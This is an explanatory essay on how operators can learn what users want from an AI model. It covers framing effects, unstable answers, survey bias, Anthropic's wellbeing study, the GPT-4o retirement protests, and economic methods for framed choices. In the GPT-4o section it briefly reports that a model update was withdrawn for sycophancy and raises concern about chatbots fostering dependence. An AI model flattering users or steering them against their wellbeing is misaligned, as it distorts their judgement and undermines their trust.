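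Krosnick and Duane Alwin had already found signs of this in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (1987). Americans chose the three most important qualities in a child from a list of 13, which some of them got in reverse order. People were more likely to choose a quality when it was near the top of the list, especially people with less schooling and a smaller vocabulary. If an operator's list of qualities for an assistant starts with "warm", some of the people who choose it will have stopped reading early.

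Low effort also complicates the usual remedy for invented opinions, which is to let people say they have none. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), Krosnick and colleagues report nine experiments in which people chose "no opinion" more often late in a questionnaire and when they were making little effort. Leaving the option out didn't make answers less consistent over time. So a "don't know" from the café owner may mean she has no view, or that she has one but is in a hurry.

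### The same question twice

The classic evidence that many people have no view comes from Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Interviewers asked the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960 whether the government should leave things like housing and electric power to private business. People's answers in one interview poorly predicted their answers two years later, but predicted their answers four years later about as well.

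Gradual changes of mind would produce a different pattern. Suppose the correlation between one interview and the next is 0.3. If opinions drift, the correlation between the first and third interviews should be about 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. But if 30% of people have fixed opinions and the other 70% answer at random, it will be 0.3 over any interval. Converse concluded that fewer than a fifth of the sample had a real and stable opinion on this question, though his other questions fitted the pattern less well. He later called the other people's answers non-attitudes.

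Christopher Achen objected in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that vague questions could produce the same figures. If everyone has a stable opinion but the question adds a new error each time, the correlation is again low and doesn't fall as the interval grows. Achen also found that unstable answers had little to do with how educated or politically interested people were, which suggested that the questions were at fault. The correlations alone can't separate the two explanations, so an operator shouldn't assume that users whose answers change have no opinion.

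Real changes of mind are less likely when only a few days pass between answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, described by eight features such as dependent children, years of life gained and past drinking. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks and passed the attention checks.

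On average, people departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who tossed a coin every time would do so about 34% of the time if the pair came up six times, and 38% if it came up ten times. So most people weren't guessing, but on the least stable pairs they departed from their usual choice more than half as often as someone tossing a coin would.

Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause, because people who took longer to answer were slightly less stable than those who answered quickly. People who weighed more of the features were also slightly less stable, and answers were less stable on pairs that people found difficult. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues) had reported a similar pattern in an earlier study with fewer people and up to ten sessions. On one disputed pair, answers that went against a person's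 usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others. A window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time, so the changed answers were mostly not accidental selections.

Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight they gave to each feature, then used those weights to score the patients. People changed their choice more often when the two patients' scores were closer. This is partly reassuring. If the café owner keeps changing her mind about whether the assistant should criticise her ideas for names, she may find the two options about equally good, in which case neither would serve her badly.

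She may also be torn between two things that both matter a great deal to her. Ruth Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) discusses telling these cases apart by slightly improving one option. A small bonus such as faster replies should decide the matter if the café owner is indifferent, but she'll probably keep wavering if she is torn.

Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired or have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer should ignore a change caused by tiredness and follow one that reflects what matters to participants, but that a record of choices doesn't show which it is.

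### Whether more thought helps

Some evidence suggests that thinking produces opinions people act on. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Persuasion* (1986), John Cacioppo, Richard Petty and colleagues asked students about the candidates eight weeks before the 1984 presidential election. The answers of students who enjoyed thinking things through predicted their later votes better than other students' answers did. But people can also act for years on a mistaken opinion they have gone over many times.

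Other experiments suggest that people who look for reasons end up with the answer that is easiest to defend. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Timothy Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home, after asking some of them to write down why they liked or disliked each one. Those students were more likely than the others to pick a humorous poster over an art print, and a few weeks later they were less happy with their choice. The researchers suggest that the appeal of a humorous poster is easier to put into words than that of an art print. Similarly, wanting the truth is easier to justify in a survey than wanting comfort. Asking the café owner to explain her answer might push her towards candour even if warmth matters more to her.

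People can also find reasons for opinions they never held. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had people rate moral statements on a trick questionnaire, which then reversed the meaning of two of the statements. When the researchers asked them to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own, and many argued for it fluently.

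The experiments in Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir's *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* (2003) help explain when effort is useful. The frame affected people who enjoyed thinking as strongly as everyone else when they saw only one version of a problem, but they were more consistent than others when they answered both. Extra thought doesn't reveal a frame that the person can't see, so asking the café owner to consider the question about candour carefully may only get the operator a more confident version of the same answer. The operator would learn more by telling her that she has said yes to both candour and unquestioning support, and asking what she makes of that.

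### Hot and cold states

A person's answer can also change with how she feels. George Loewenstein's *Out of Control* (1996) describes how hunger, craving, pain and anger affect people's decisions. In these *hot* states, people give great weight to whatever would relieve the feeling, and they expect to go on wanting it. In *cold* states, they underestimate how strongly such feelings will affect them. Loewenstein later called this mismatch an empathy gap, because people fail to imagine themselves in the other state.

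In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack that they would get a week later, at a time of day when they would probably be hungry. Of those who were hungry when they chose, 78% picked something unhealthy, compared with 56% of those who had just eaten. Both groups chose from the same snacks for the same delivery time.

If the café owner gets the operator's survey late at night, when she is lonely and worried about money, she may ask for a gentler assistant in all her future conversations, including the ones about tax. If it arrives by email the next morning, she may forget how she feels at night and ask for blunt criticism. The morning answer isn't necessarily the more reflective one, because a calm person can misunderstand her own distress, and her choice will also apply the next time she is awake at midnight.

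Jay Christensen-Szalanski found an especially clear case in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values* (1984). He asked women about anaesthesia a month before they gave birth, during labour and a month afterwards. Before labour, most wanted to avoid it. They changed their minds during active labour, then returned to their original preference afterwards. Most women wanted to avoid anaesthesia at two of the three stages, but they weren't in pain at either, so counting the answers can't settle how much weight to give the preference they expressed during labour.

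### What people get used to

Hot states are temporary, but heavy use can permanently change a person's standards. Someone who has had a year of warm replies may find an ordinary one cold, just as someone used to sweetened coffee finds unsweetened coffee bitter. Habituation can also make use less enjoyable without weakening the habit. In the month-long trial, people enjoyed relationship-seeking AI less over time but wanted it more.

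Interrupting constant use is one way to find out how much a preference depends on it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues paid people to stay off Facebook for four weeks. Afterwards, they used it less and asked for less money to give it up again, so their earlier valuations partly reflected their daily use. The later valuations could still be wrong, since people can also adjust to losing something good.

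### Who chooses to answer

Attached users are more likely to respond when an operator asks, for example, whether its users want a more companionable assistant. Attachment therefore affects the results even if every respondent is calm and thoughtful.

| | Share of all users | Share of respondents | Want a more companionable assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Everyone else | 80% | 40% | 40% |

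The survey shows 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64% in favour. The true figure is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%. The operator would announce that nearly two-thirds of its users want a change that most of them don't want, even though every respondent answered carefully and honestly.

An operator that knows who its heavy users are can correct for this by weighting each group by its share of all users. But the correction assumes that the light users who answered resemble those who didn't. If 30% of all light users want the change, and those who want it were more likely to fill in the form, reweighting will give 48% when the true figure for all users is 40%.

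Weighting also requires choosing whether to count people or conversations. Each thumbs-up rates one conversation, so people who have more conversations get more votes. If heavy users account for 75% of conversations and vote in line with their views, the ratings will show 70% support. Some people would defend this on the grounds that heavy users are more affected by the change. But it gives users who come to depend on the assistant more influence over how it treats everyone else.

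Very large samples don't solve the problem. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to an AI interviewer, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did so. The Decoder's *Claude survey* warns that the sample has a significant bias. People who had tried Claude once and disliked it had little reason to spend time on the interview.

### Anthropic's wellbeing study

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026) directly examines how attached people are. The researchers surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, and compared their answers with their usage records.

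In March, 86% of the respondents called their use of AI a considered choice, and 38% said that they sometimes used it out of habit rather than need. The two figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% must have said both. Both answers can be true of the same person. The café owner may have decided to use an assistant for her business and also open it out of habit in the queue at the bank. But neither percentage is a precise count, because agreement bias may have raised both figures and people find it hard to notice their own habits.

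Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), an account from a Chinese business news site, reports that the time people spent on Claude.ai, the days they were active and the number of conversations they had were almost unrelated to four measures of wellbeing. The heaviest 5% and 1% of users didn't report significantly lower wellbeing, though these groups were small. How deliberately people used AI was more closely related to wellbeing, with correlations of 0.36 for self-knowledge, 0.29 for relationships, 0.21 for feeling capable and 0.17 for life satisfaction. The last two correlations weakened when the researchers allowed for people who rate everything highly.

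These results are evidence against assuming that the product harms every heavy user. They don't show that heavy use is harmless, because it could help some people and harm others without changing the average. According to Anews, a Turkish news site, Anthropic says it can't tell whether wellbeing affects AI use, AI use affects wellbeing, or something else affects both.

The sample has the same weakness as the invented survey. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic*, the company acknowledges that participants were paid volunteers, that heavy users and subscribers were overrepresented, and that it wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales. Only 28% completed the follow-up, and people who had reduced their use of Claude were more likely to drop out.

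The uneven dropout matters because two of the answers changed. Huxiu reports that the people who stayed agreed significantly less in September than in March that they controlled how much they used AI and that using it was a considered choice, though their overall score for deliberate use didn't change significantly. Those who had cut back might have reported more control, since they had just exercised it, or less, if they had cut back because they had lost it. The study can't show which, because many of them didn't answer.

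Huxiu also reports that users who said they had handed a skill over to AI, or had lost one, didn't rate their overall abilities significantly lower than other people did. Anthropic suggests that people may have begun to count what they can do with AI as their own ability. If so, they could become more dependent without feeling less capable, and a survey of how capable people feel wouldn't detect the change.

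Experiments can avoid some of these problems. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Those who stopped for fourteen days became less lonely than the others, and the difference persisted two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also saw more people in person, partly because they asked others for help with tasks they would have given to the AI. Most participants had used AI for productivity, not company, so they might never have mentioned loneliness in a survey about the product. But the effect on loneliness was modest, and people unwilling to go two weeks without AI may not have signed up.

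### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Large numbers of users protested, many under the tag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. The protests resumed after OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

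Demand for GPT-4o was higher than the 0.1% suggests, because only paying customers could choose it and they had to pick it over the default. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is hundreds of thousands of people. The protests make the demand look more widespread than it was, because users who were indifferent to the change had no reason to post.

The protesters also wanted different things. Huiqian Lai examined 1,482 posts for *"Please, Don't Kill the Only Model That Still Feels Human"* (2026). Some people had built their work around GPT-4o, and others thought of it as a companion. Lai found that the loss of choice did much to turn these individual complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. Someone angry at not being consulted might have accepted the change with a few months' notice, but someone who had lost a companion probably wouldn't have.

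Some of these wishes fit the working definition of a reflective value quite well. People who asked for GPT-4o in August and again in February had held the same view for six months, during which they could compare it with its successors. Few survey answers are based on that much experience. Many protesters also plainly endorsed their attachment.

It is harder to tell whether their wishes were informed. OpenAI had withdrawn an April 2025 update to GPT-4o for being sycophantic, and people who have had a model agree with them for a year may not be able to tell how it has affected their judgement. Many also wrote their posts while upset, just after losing the model. Their grief shows that the model mattered to them, but not whether it was good for them, since people can badly miss both friends and cigarettes.

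Users' attachment to GPT-4o is not a reason to ignore their opinions of it, because attachment is a normal part of valuing something over a long period. A woman's opinion of her oldest friend still counts even though she would miss him. If OpenAI listened only to people with no attachment to GPT-4o, it would be relying on people who don't know what a year with it is like. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a better test during the August protests. He thought it would be bad if ChatGPT made people feel better while steering them away from their longer-term wellbeing, however they defined it, or if they wanted to use it less and felt unable to. A company can't tell whether either is true of a particular user just by knowing that the user is attached.

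OpenAI may have had good reasons to retire GPT-4o whatever its users wanted, such as safety or the cost of running it. But if it wanted to know whether people would stand by their attachment to the model, it needed to ask people who had stopped using it as well as the protesters. Some paying customers presumably stopped choosing GPT-4o of their own accord between August and February. They had experienced both being attached to it and stopping, and they had no reason to join a protest.

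## Working out preferences from answers that change with the question

Suppose an operator wants to know how the assistant should behave when it notices a mistake in a user's plan. Candour means that it mentions the mistake before it helps, and support means that it helps without bringing the mistake up. The operator runs a split ballot, so chance decides which of two questions each user gets:

- "Should the assistant tell you about the mistake, or leave you to find it yourself?"
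- "Should the assistant stop to criticise your plan, or get on with helping you?"

Suppose 78% of users choose candour with the "tell you" wording and 54% with the "criticise" wording. If both questions describe the same two assistants, the 24-point gap comes from the wording, and neither figure alone measures what users want. Economists have worked out what two such figures together imply, but only by making assumptions that the figures can't confirm.

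### Recording the frame with the choice

Standard economic theory describes a choice by a set of options, A, and the option the person picks from it. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, add a frame, f, which is something the person can observe that affects her choice but has no bearing on a rational assessment of the options, such as the order of a list, the default, or a deadline. They write c(A, f) = x to mean that the person picks x from A under the frame f. For the café owner, c({candour, support}, "tell you") might be candour, while c({candour, support}, "criticise") is support.

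An operator that stores users' answers without recording how each question was asked can lose all the information those answers held about what users prefer. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a person gives each option a weight, multiplies it by the number of advertisements for that option, and picks the option with the highest result. With enough advertising she will pick anything, so a list of the options she has ever picked carries no information about her preferences. An observer who also knows the number of advertisements can tell which option she gives the most weight from a choice she made when every option had equally many.

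### The Bernheim–Rangel rule

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a rule for comparing options when a person's choices depend on the frame. Option x is better for her than option y only if she never chooses y when x is available, regardless of the frame or the other options. They write this as x P* y.

Suppose the café owner chooses candour under some wordings and support under others. But when either of these is available, she never chooses an assistant that assures her the figures are right if it knows they are wrong. By this rule, candour and support are both better for her than false assurance, but neither is better than the other.

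The rule can't rank options in a circle. If it ranked each of three options below one of the others, she could never choose any of them from a menu of all three, but she would have to choose something. The rule also never ranks an option she chose from a menu below anything else on that menu. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this second property ranks more pairs of options.

The rule still leaves many options unranked, because one contrary answer cancels a ranking. Each wording the operator adds can therefore only reduce the number of conclusions. The rule also counts every choice equally. Salant and Rubinstein describe someone who considers only the first few options on a list and picks the best of those. If the café owner has time to read only the first option, support, she picks it, but if she has time to read both, she picks candour. Her choice of support shows only that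 it was listed first, yet under the rule it is enough to leave the two unranked.

Bernheim and Rangel would let an analyst discard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, a mistake that doesn't show they are willing to be hit. Similarly, an operator could discard answers from users who turn out to have misread the question. Bernheim and Rangel are warier of favouring the option a person chooses most often, because an analyst can invent any number of variations on a frame. For example, an operator could write nine wordings that favour support and one that favours candour, then report that users usually choose support.

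### What one answer from each user can show

To apply the rule, an operator needs each person's choices under several frames, but a split ballot gives only one answer per person. Goldin and Reck's *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018; final version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2020) shows what split-ballot data can establish about a whole group.

Let 1 stand for candour and 0 for support. Let 1 also stand for the "tell you" wording, which pushes people towards candour, and 0 for the "criticise" wording. For each user i, Dᵢ is the wording she gets, Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0) are the answers she would give to the two wordings, and Y*ᵢ is the option she prefers. The operator knows Dᵢ and one of the two answers. The method rests on four assumptions:

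| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Frame separability | The wording does not alter what a user prefers | Y*ᵢ does not depend on D |
| Frame exogeneity | Which wording a user gets is unrelated to how she would answer, as when chance decides | (Yᵢ(0), Yᵢ(1)) ⊥ Dᵢ |
| Frame monotonicity | The wording pushes everyone the same way or not at all | Yᵢ(1) ≥ Yᵢ(0) for all i |
| Consistency principle | A user who would give the same answer to both wordings prefers the option she chooses | If Yᵢ(0) = Yᵢ(1), then Yᵢ = Y*ᵢ |

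The "criticise" wording pushes users away from candour, so by monotonicity, the 54% who chose candour with it would also have chosen candour with "tell you". The "tell you" wording pushes users towards candour, so the 22% who chose support with it would also have chosen support with "criticise". Because the wordings were assigned at random, both percentages apply to users in general. The remaining 24% are frame-sensitive, meaning their answers depend on the wording.

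Consistent respondents therefore make up 54% + 22% = 76% of users. If Y(1) and Y(0) are the shares choosing candour under each wording, the share of consistent respondents who prefer candour is

Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1)) = 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.22) ≈ 0.71

The operator has learned this without knowing whether any particular user is consistent, but it hasn't learned what the frame-sensitive users prefer. The share of all users who prefer candour is therefore somewhere between 54%, if the frame-sensitive users all prefer support, and 78%, if they all prefer candour. An operator that announced "71% of our users want candour" would be misrepresenting a result about three-quarters of its users as a result about all of them.

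A common alternative is to average the answers to both wordings, which here gives 66%. Goldin and Reck (2018) show in *The analysis of survey data with framing effects* that such an average generally doesn't measure anything useful. The 66% includes half of the frame-sensitive users as wanting candour only because half of them got the "tell you" wording. If three-quarters of users had got it, the average would be 72%. This could matter if the operator had promised to change the default only with two-thirds support, because only the second figure reaches that threshold.

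Bloem and Rahman (2024), in *What I Say Depends on How You Ask*, discuss how randomising the wording can help with bias in measuring attitudes. This is largely compatible with Goldin and Reck's position. Randomising makes the 78% and the 54% comparable, and Goldin and Reck object to averaging the two figures and stopping there.

Goldin and Reck applied their method to pension data from a large American firm that changed its default in 1998. When new employees had to sign up for the plan, 49.1% joined. When the firm enrolled them unless they opted out, 85.9% stayed in. Under the method's four assumptions, 63.2% of employees would have made the same choice under either default, and 77.7% of those preferred to be in the plan. The share of all employees who preferred to be in it could be anywhere from 49.1% to 85.9%, so even a very large dataset can leave a wide range when the framing strongly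 affects people's choices.

### Users who react against the question

The "tell you" wording is a leading question, since few people like the idea of being left to find a mistake themselves. Some users will notice that it pushes them towards candour and choose support because of it. Others will resent the word "criticise" and choose candour. Anyone who would do both violates monotonicity, and Goldin and Reck call such people frame-defiers. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025), a study of products that sellers display, recommend or label, likewise starts from the observation that marketing affects different consumers differently.

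The split ballot can't reveal whether there are any defiers. These two populations would both produce 78% and 54%:

| | No defiers | 10% defiers |
|---|---|---|
| Choose candour either way | 54% | 44% |
| Choose support either way | 22% | 12% |
| Go along with the wording | 24% | 34% |
| Go against the wording | 0% | 10% |
| Candour among consistent respondents | 71% | 79% |

The formula gives 71% in both cases because it counts half of the defiers as consistently preferring candour and the other half as consistently preferring support. This pulls the result towards 50%, so if the operator drops monotonicity but keeps the other assumptions, it can still conclude that at least 71% of consistent respondents prefer candour. Goldin and Reck (2016) point out in *Framing Effects in Survey Research* that the adjusted figure is biased in such cases, but less so than the plain average, which here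 is 66%.

Dropping monotonicity widens the range for all users more, to between 32% and 100%. The lower end requires 22% of users to be defiers and every frame-sensitive user, defiers included, to prefer support. That is far-fetched but possible, so most users could prefer support even though a majority chose candour under each wording.

An operator can check for defiers by comparing subgroups. If the "tell you" wording lowered the share choosing candour among lawyers, for example, some lawyers must be defiers. Goldin and Reck ran this check on the pension data and found that automatic enrolment raised participation in every group they could observe. The check can disprove monotonicity but not prove it, because a group's share can rise even if a few of its members are defiers.

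### Wordings that ask different things

"Stop to criticise" may make a user picture a harsh assistant, while "tell you" suggests a tactful one. A user can consistently want tactful correction and reject harsh correction. The method would count her as frame-sensitive, even though she was answering two different questions and meant both answers.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest telling a frame from a feature of the options by imagining that somebody else chooses for the user. A red car is red whoever picks it, so colour is a feature of the car. The order of the answers on a survey would make no difference to the user if somebody else were choosing, so it is a frame. She would still have to put up with a harsh tone in the assistant's replies, so tone is a feature of the options. To vary the frame without changing the options, the operator could show everyone the same two sample replies and change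 only the sentence that introduces them.

People can also take a default as advice, and Goldin and Reck considered whether employees had done so with the pension plan. If they had, employees the firm hadn't enrolled automatically should also have moved their contributions towards the new default rate, but they didn't. An operator could run a similar test by telling some users what the default is without applying it to them.

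Random assignment is easier to arrange, but the groups must still be comparable among the people who answer. If some users close the form because they dislike the word "criticise", the people left in that group will no longer resemble those who saw the other wording. Comparing how many people in each group finish the survey will reveal the worst cases.

### What to make of the frame-sensitive users

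Some of the 24% whose answers change with the wording may have no underlying preference, as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's objection to the idea of an inner rational agent would suggest. If so, there is no true figure between 54% and 78% for the operator to find. Goldin and Reck accept that anyone who takes this view can analyze only the preferences of the consistent respondents.

If frame-sensitive users have preferences, the operator can't assume those preferences match everyone else's. People who care strongly about candour may be less swayed by how a question is asked than people who mildly prefer support. In the pension data, sensitivity to the default and preference for the plan were strongly related.

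Goldin and Reck suggest comparing frame-sensitive users with consistent respondents who are similar in other ways. Suppose half the users are experienced and half are new:

| | Candour, "tell you" | Candour, "criticise" | Consistent | Candour among consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced users | 80% | 70% | 90% | 78% |
| New users | 76% | 38% | 62% | 61% |
| All users | 78% | 54% | 76% | 71% |

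Experienced users count for more in the 71% because more of them are consistent. If frame-sensitive users want the same things as consistent users with the same level of experience, the share for everyone is the average of 78% and 61%, or just under 70%. But the frame-sensitive new users may differ from the other new users in ways the operator hasn't recorded.

Another approach is to change how easily the frame sways people without changing what they prefer. Goldin and Reck call anything that does this a decision quality instrument, and their examples include time pressure and memorising a ten-digit number. Suppose the figures of 78% and 54% came from users who had to answer quickly, and that with unlimited time the figures are 70% and 56%. The share of users who answer consistently rises from 76% to 86%, but the share who choose candour under both frames rises only from 54% to 56%. So 10%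 of users became consistent when they had more time, and only a fifth of those prefer candour. If the 14% who are still inconsistent resemble them, about 59% of all users prefer candour, compared with 71% of those who were consistent from the start.

This estimate depends on the questionable assumption that extra time makes people consistent without changing their preferences. Wilson and colleagues' poster experiment suggests that extra thought can change what people choose, and LeBoeuf and Shafir's experiments suggest that it may not reduce framing effects.

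### Asking the same person twice

An operator that asks each user the question in both wordings can see who answers consistently, who follows the wording and who goes against it (the defiers). It no longer has to assume that there are no defiers (monotonicity), and it could tell a population with none from one where they make up 10%.

The café owner may remember her first answer. If she repeats it to avoid looking fickle, she will seem consistent when she isn't. Or she may realise that the two questions amount to the same thing and work out an answer that fits both. That answer may be more thoughtful, but it no longer shows how she would have answered the second wording alone. The operator can randomise the order of the wordings and treat everyone's first answers as an ordinary split ballot, since memory can't have affected those. If far fewer people change their answers between wordings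 than the first answers imply, memory is the likely reason.

Waiting a few weeks makes it harder for people to remember their first answer, but also gives them time to change their minds. Some people also answer inconsistently even when the wording stays the same, as Keswani and colleagues found when they repeated questions about kidney patients. To allow for this, the operator can give one group the same wording twice. If 15% of that group change their answers, compared with 35% of those whose wording changed, the wording accounts for roughly 20 of the 35 points.

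Repeating the same wording also exposes a weakness of the split ballot. Suppose 20% of users choose at random between candour and support. About half of them will choose candour under either wording, so they don't add to the gap between the wordings, and the formula counts them all as consistent. In the café example, they would account for 10 of the 54 points for candour and 10 of the 22 for support. Among users who really are consistent, 44 out of 56, or 79%, would prefer candour. If everyone chose at random, candour would get 50% under both wordings, and the formula would count every user as having a firm preference.

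The operator could also show people their conflicting answers. Benjamin and colleagues did something similar with 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. When a student's choices broke the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let the student reconsider. On average, the revised choices fitted every axiom better except one related to regret. That exception is some evidence that students weren't just giving the answers the researchers seemed to want.

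Bernheim and Rangel doubt that asking a person to choose between her own conflicting answers can settle which one to respect, because that choice is also made at a particular time and under a particular frame. This is a good reason not to treat her revised answer as final, but a weaker reason to ignore it, since she now knows about a conflict she couldn't see when she gave either original answer.

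### Consistent answers can still be poor ones

A respondent counts as consistent only across the wordings the operator tried. Suppose support for candour falls to 40% under a third wording, and that users who change their answers between wordings all change in the same direction. Then 40% favour candour every time and 22% never do, so the consistent share falls to 62%, of whom 65% favour candour. The operator may have found 71% only because it stopped at two wordings.

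The consistency principle also fails when people make the same mistake under every frame. Goldin and Reck give the example of impatient people choosing between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. Making the larger payment the default changes the choice of those who go along with defaults. The others take the smaller payment whatever the default is, and some of them would prefer the larger one if they gave the future the weight they think it deserves. The method counts their impatience as a preference, because it can only remove mistakes that come from the frame the analyst has varied.

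The café owner might choose support under every wording because she believes her figures are complete. Another user might do so because his assistant has always been supportive and he has never pictured anything else. Neither answer depends on the operator's wording, so both users belong to the 22%. Of the conditions in the working definition of a reflective value, a split ballot tests whether answers are robust to equivalent wording, and a second round some weeks later tests whether they are stable. Neither tests whether users know what each kind of assistant tends to lead to, or whether they would endorse the operator's conclusion about them. Salant and Rubinstein have the more basic reservation that what a person chooses is separate from what is good for her, and that equating the two requires a strong assumption.

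Facts about consequences are relevant to a rational assessment, so they are not a frame, and the operator should not discard answers that change when users learn them. Suppose the operator tells half of its users how often an unmentioned mistake has cost people money, and 78% of them choose candour, compared with 54% of those who weren't told. Keeping only the answers that don't change, as with the split ballot, would set aside the 24% whose answers depend on the facts. That group would include the café owner, who would want to hear about the tax once she knew what missing it could cost.

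## Ways of helping users reflect before they answer

Someone who has never thought about how an assistant should treat her plans can't give a considered answer, however fairly the operator words the question. She may need facts, examples, other people's reasons, or just a follow-up question. Researchers and companies have built procedures around each of these. But anything that helps her reflect can also influence her conclusions, so it is often hard to tell whether she worked out a view herself or picked it up from the procedure.

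| Procedure | What the user gets | What she does | What the operator gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from a model | A series of questions that build on her answers | Answers them for a few minutes | A transcript from which a model can predict her choices |
| Criticism of examples | Examples of behaviour, and a guess at the standard she is applying | Explains her verdicts and corrects the guess | A model that judges new behaviour by her standard |
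| Moral graph | A difficult request that someone might send to a chatbot | Says what the chatbot should pay attention to, then compares other people's values | A map of which values people consider wiser |
| Deliberative poll | Briefing material, a discussion group and experts to question | Answers the same survey before and after | The change in opinion |
| AI-led interview | Open questions with follow-ups | Talks about her hopes and worries | Transcripts and categories |
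| Standing rule | A record of her own use | Sets a limit or writes an instruction | The rule, and a record of whether she keeps it |

### Letting a model ask the questions

People who write down what they want have to anticipate the cases their description will apply to. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had the language model GPT-4 do the anticipating. They call the method generative active task elicitation:

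1. The researchers tell the model what it has to find out, such as which articles someone likes to read.
2. The model reads the conversation so far and writes the question that it expects to be most informative. In one version it asks open-ended questions, in another yes-or-no questions, and in a third it makes up borderline cases for the person to judge.
3. After five minutes of this, a model reads the transcript and estimates how likely the person is to say yes to each of a set of new cases.
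4. The person judges the same cases.

The method's score for each case is the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. If the model estimated an 80% chance of a yes and the person said no, the score is 0.2. Li and colleagues measured, minute by minute, how much this score improved on the model's score without any information about the person.

The 388 participants each judged either which of 16 articles they would read, in which of 28 situations stealing a loaf of bread would be acceptable, or which of 54 strings of characters looked like email addresses. Some participants wrote a description of their preferences instead of answering questions, and in the article task, others labelled real articles. Open-ended questions worked better than the alternatives for articles and email addresses, and about as well as people's own descriptions for the bread task. Participants found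 answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less so. The lead of open-ended questions at the end of the five minutes was not always statistically significant, so part of their advantage was speed.

The email task shows why written descriptions don't fully capture people's judgements. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". On average, the model predicted people's judgements slightly worse with their descriptions than without them, though this may have been chance. People also overestimated how much they had covered. Those who described their taste in articles rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards.

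The café owner's instruction to point out flaws before helping is one such description. A question from a model, such as "What if you only wanted help with a name?", might make her realise that she had been thinking of business plans when she wrote the instruction.

The questions can also stay on one topic for too long, so the transcript contains little about the user's other interests. When Li and colleagues tried the model Mixtral, one user mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, and the model kept asking about it for more than ten turns. When the user asked to talk about running instead, it asked whether they had read about running as a way to build resilience in a post-apocalyptic scenario.

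To see whether the dialogue changed people's views, Li and colleagues compared how often people who had talked to the model and people who had written a description answered yes to each test case. They found no shift. This is reassuring, although the comparison would miss changes in opposite directions that cancelled out. The result also suggests that the dialogue mainly helped people communicate views they would have reached anyway. As in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, a good prediction doesn't show that a view is reflective. The café owner, for example, wouldn't learn about the tax by answering the model's questions.

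### Criticising examples

A more ambitious system tries to help people build a standard as well as report one. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, call it Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment:

1. The user names a value that she wants an AI agent to follow, such as respect.
2. The system sorts a large pool of recordings of the agent's behaviour into groups and shows her the most typical recording from each. She says whether the agent acted respectfully, and why.
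3. A language model guesses which features of the behaviour she is relying on and suggests others that she could consider. She corrects the guess, and can go back over the first recordings if her definition has changed.
4. The system finds the recording that it is least sure how she would judge, and asks her about it.
5. The whole conversation becomes the instructions for a language model that judges new behaviour by her definition.

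In the fourth step, the system calculates its uncertainty about a recording from the probabilities it gives to the two possible verdicts:

U = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, U is 1. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, U is 0.2, and asking is less useful.

In the first study in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched a simulated agent pick apples on a small grid that it shared with three neighbours. They had a reflective dialogue, which took 16 minutes on average, and then labelled 50 recordings. The researchers tested each person's model on 20 of these. The models' accuracy was 68%, on a measure where guessing gets 50%. A version without the reflective dialogue reached 59%. A small neural network trained on 30 of the person's own labels also reached 59%, while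 one trained on everybody's labels reached 48%.

The 48% figure is a reason for operators to be cautious about pooling their users' ratings. Between them, participants used 12 features to judge whether the agent was respectful, such as whether it stayed in its own orchard or cleared rubbish before taking apples, and only one pair used the same set. If users disagree as much about what "supportive" means, a single model of support will suit few of them.

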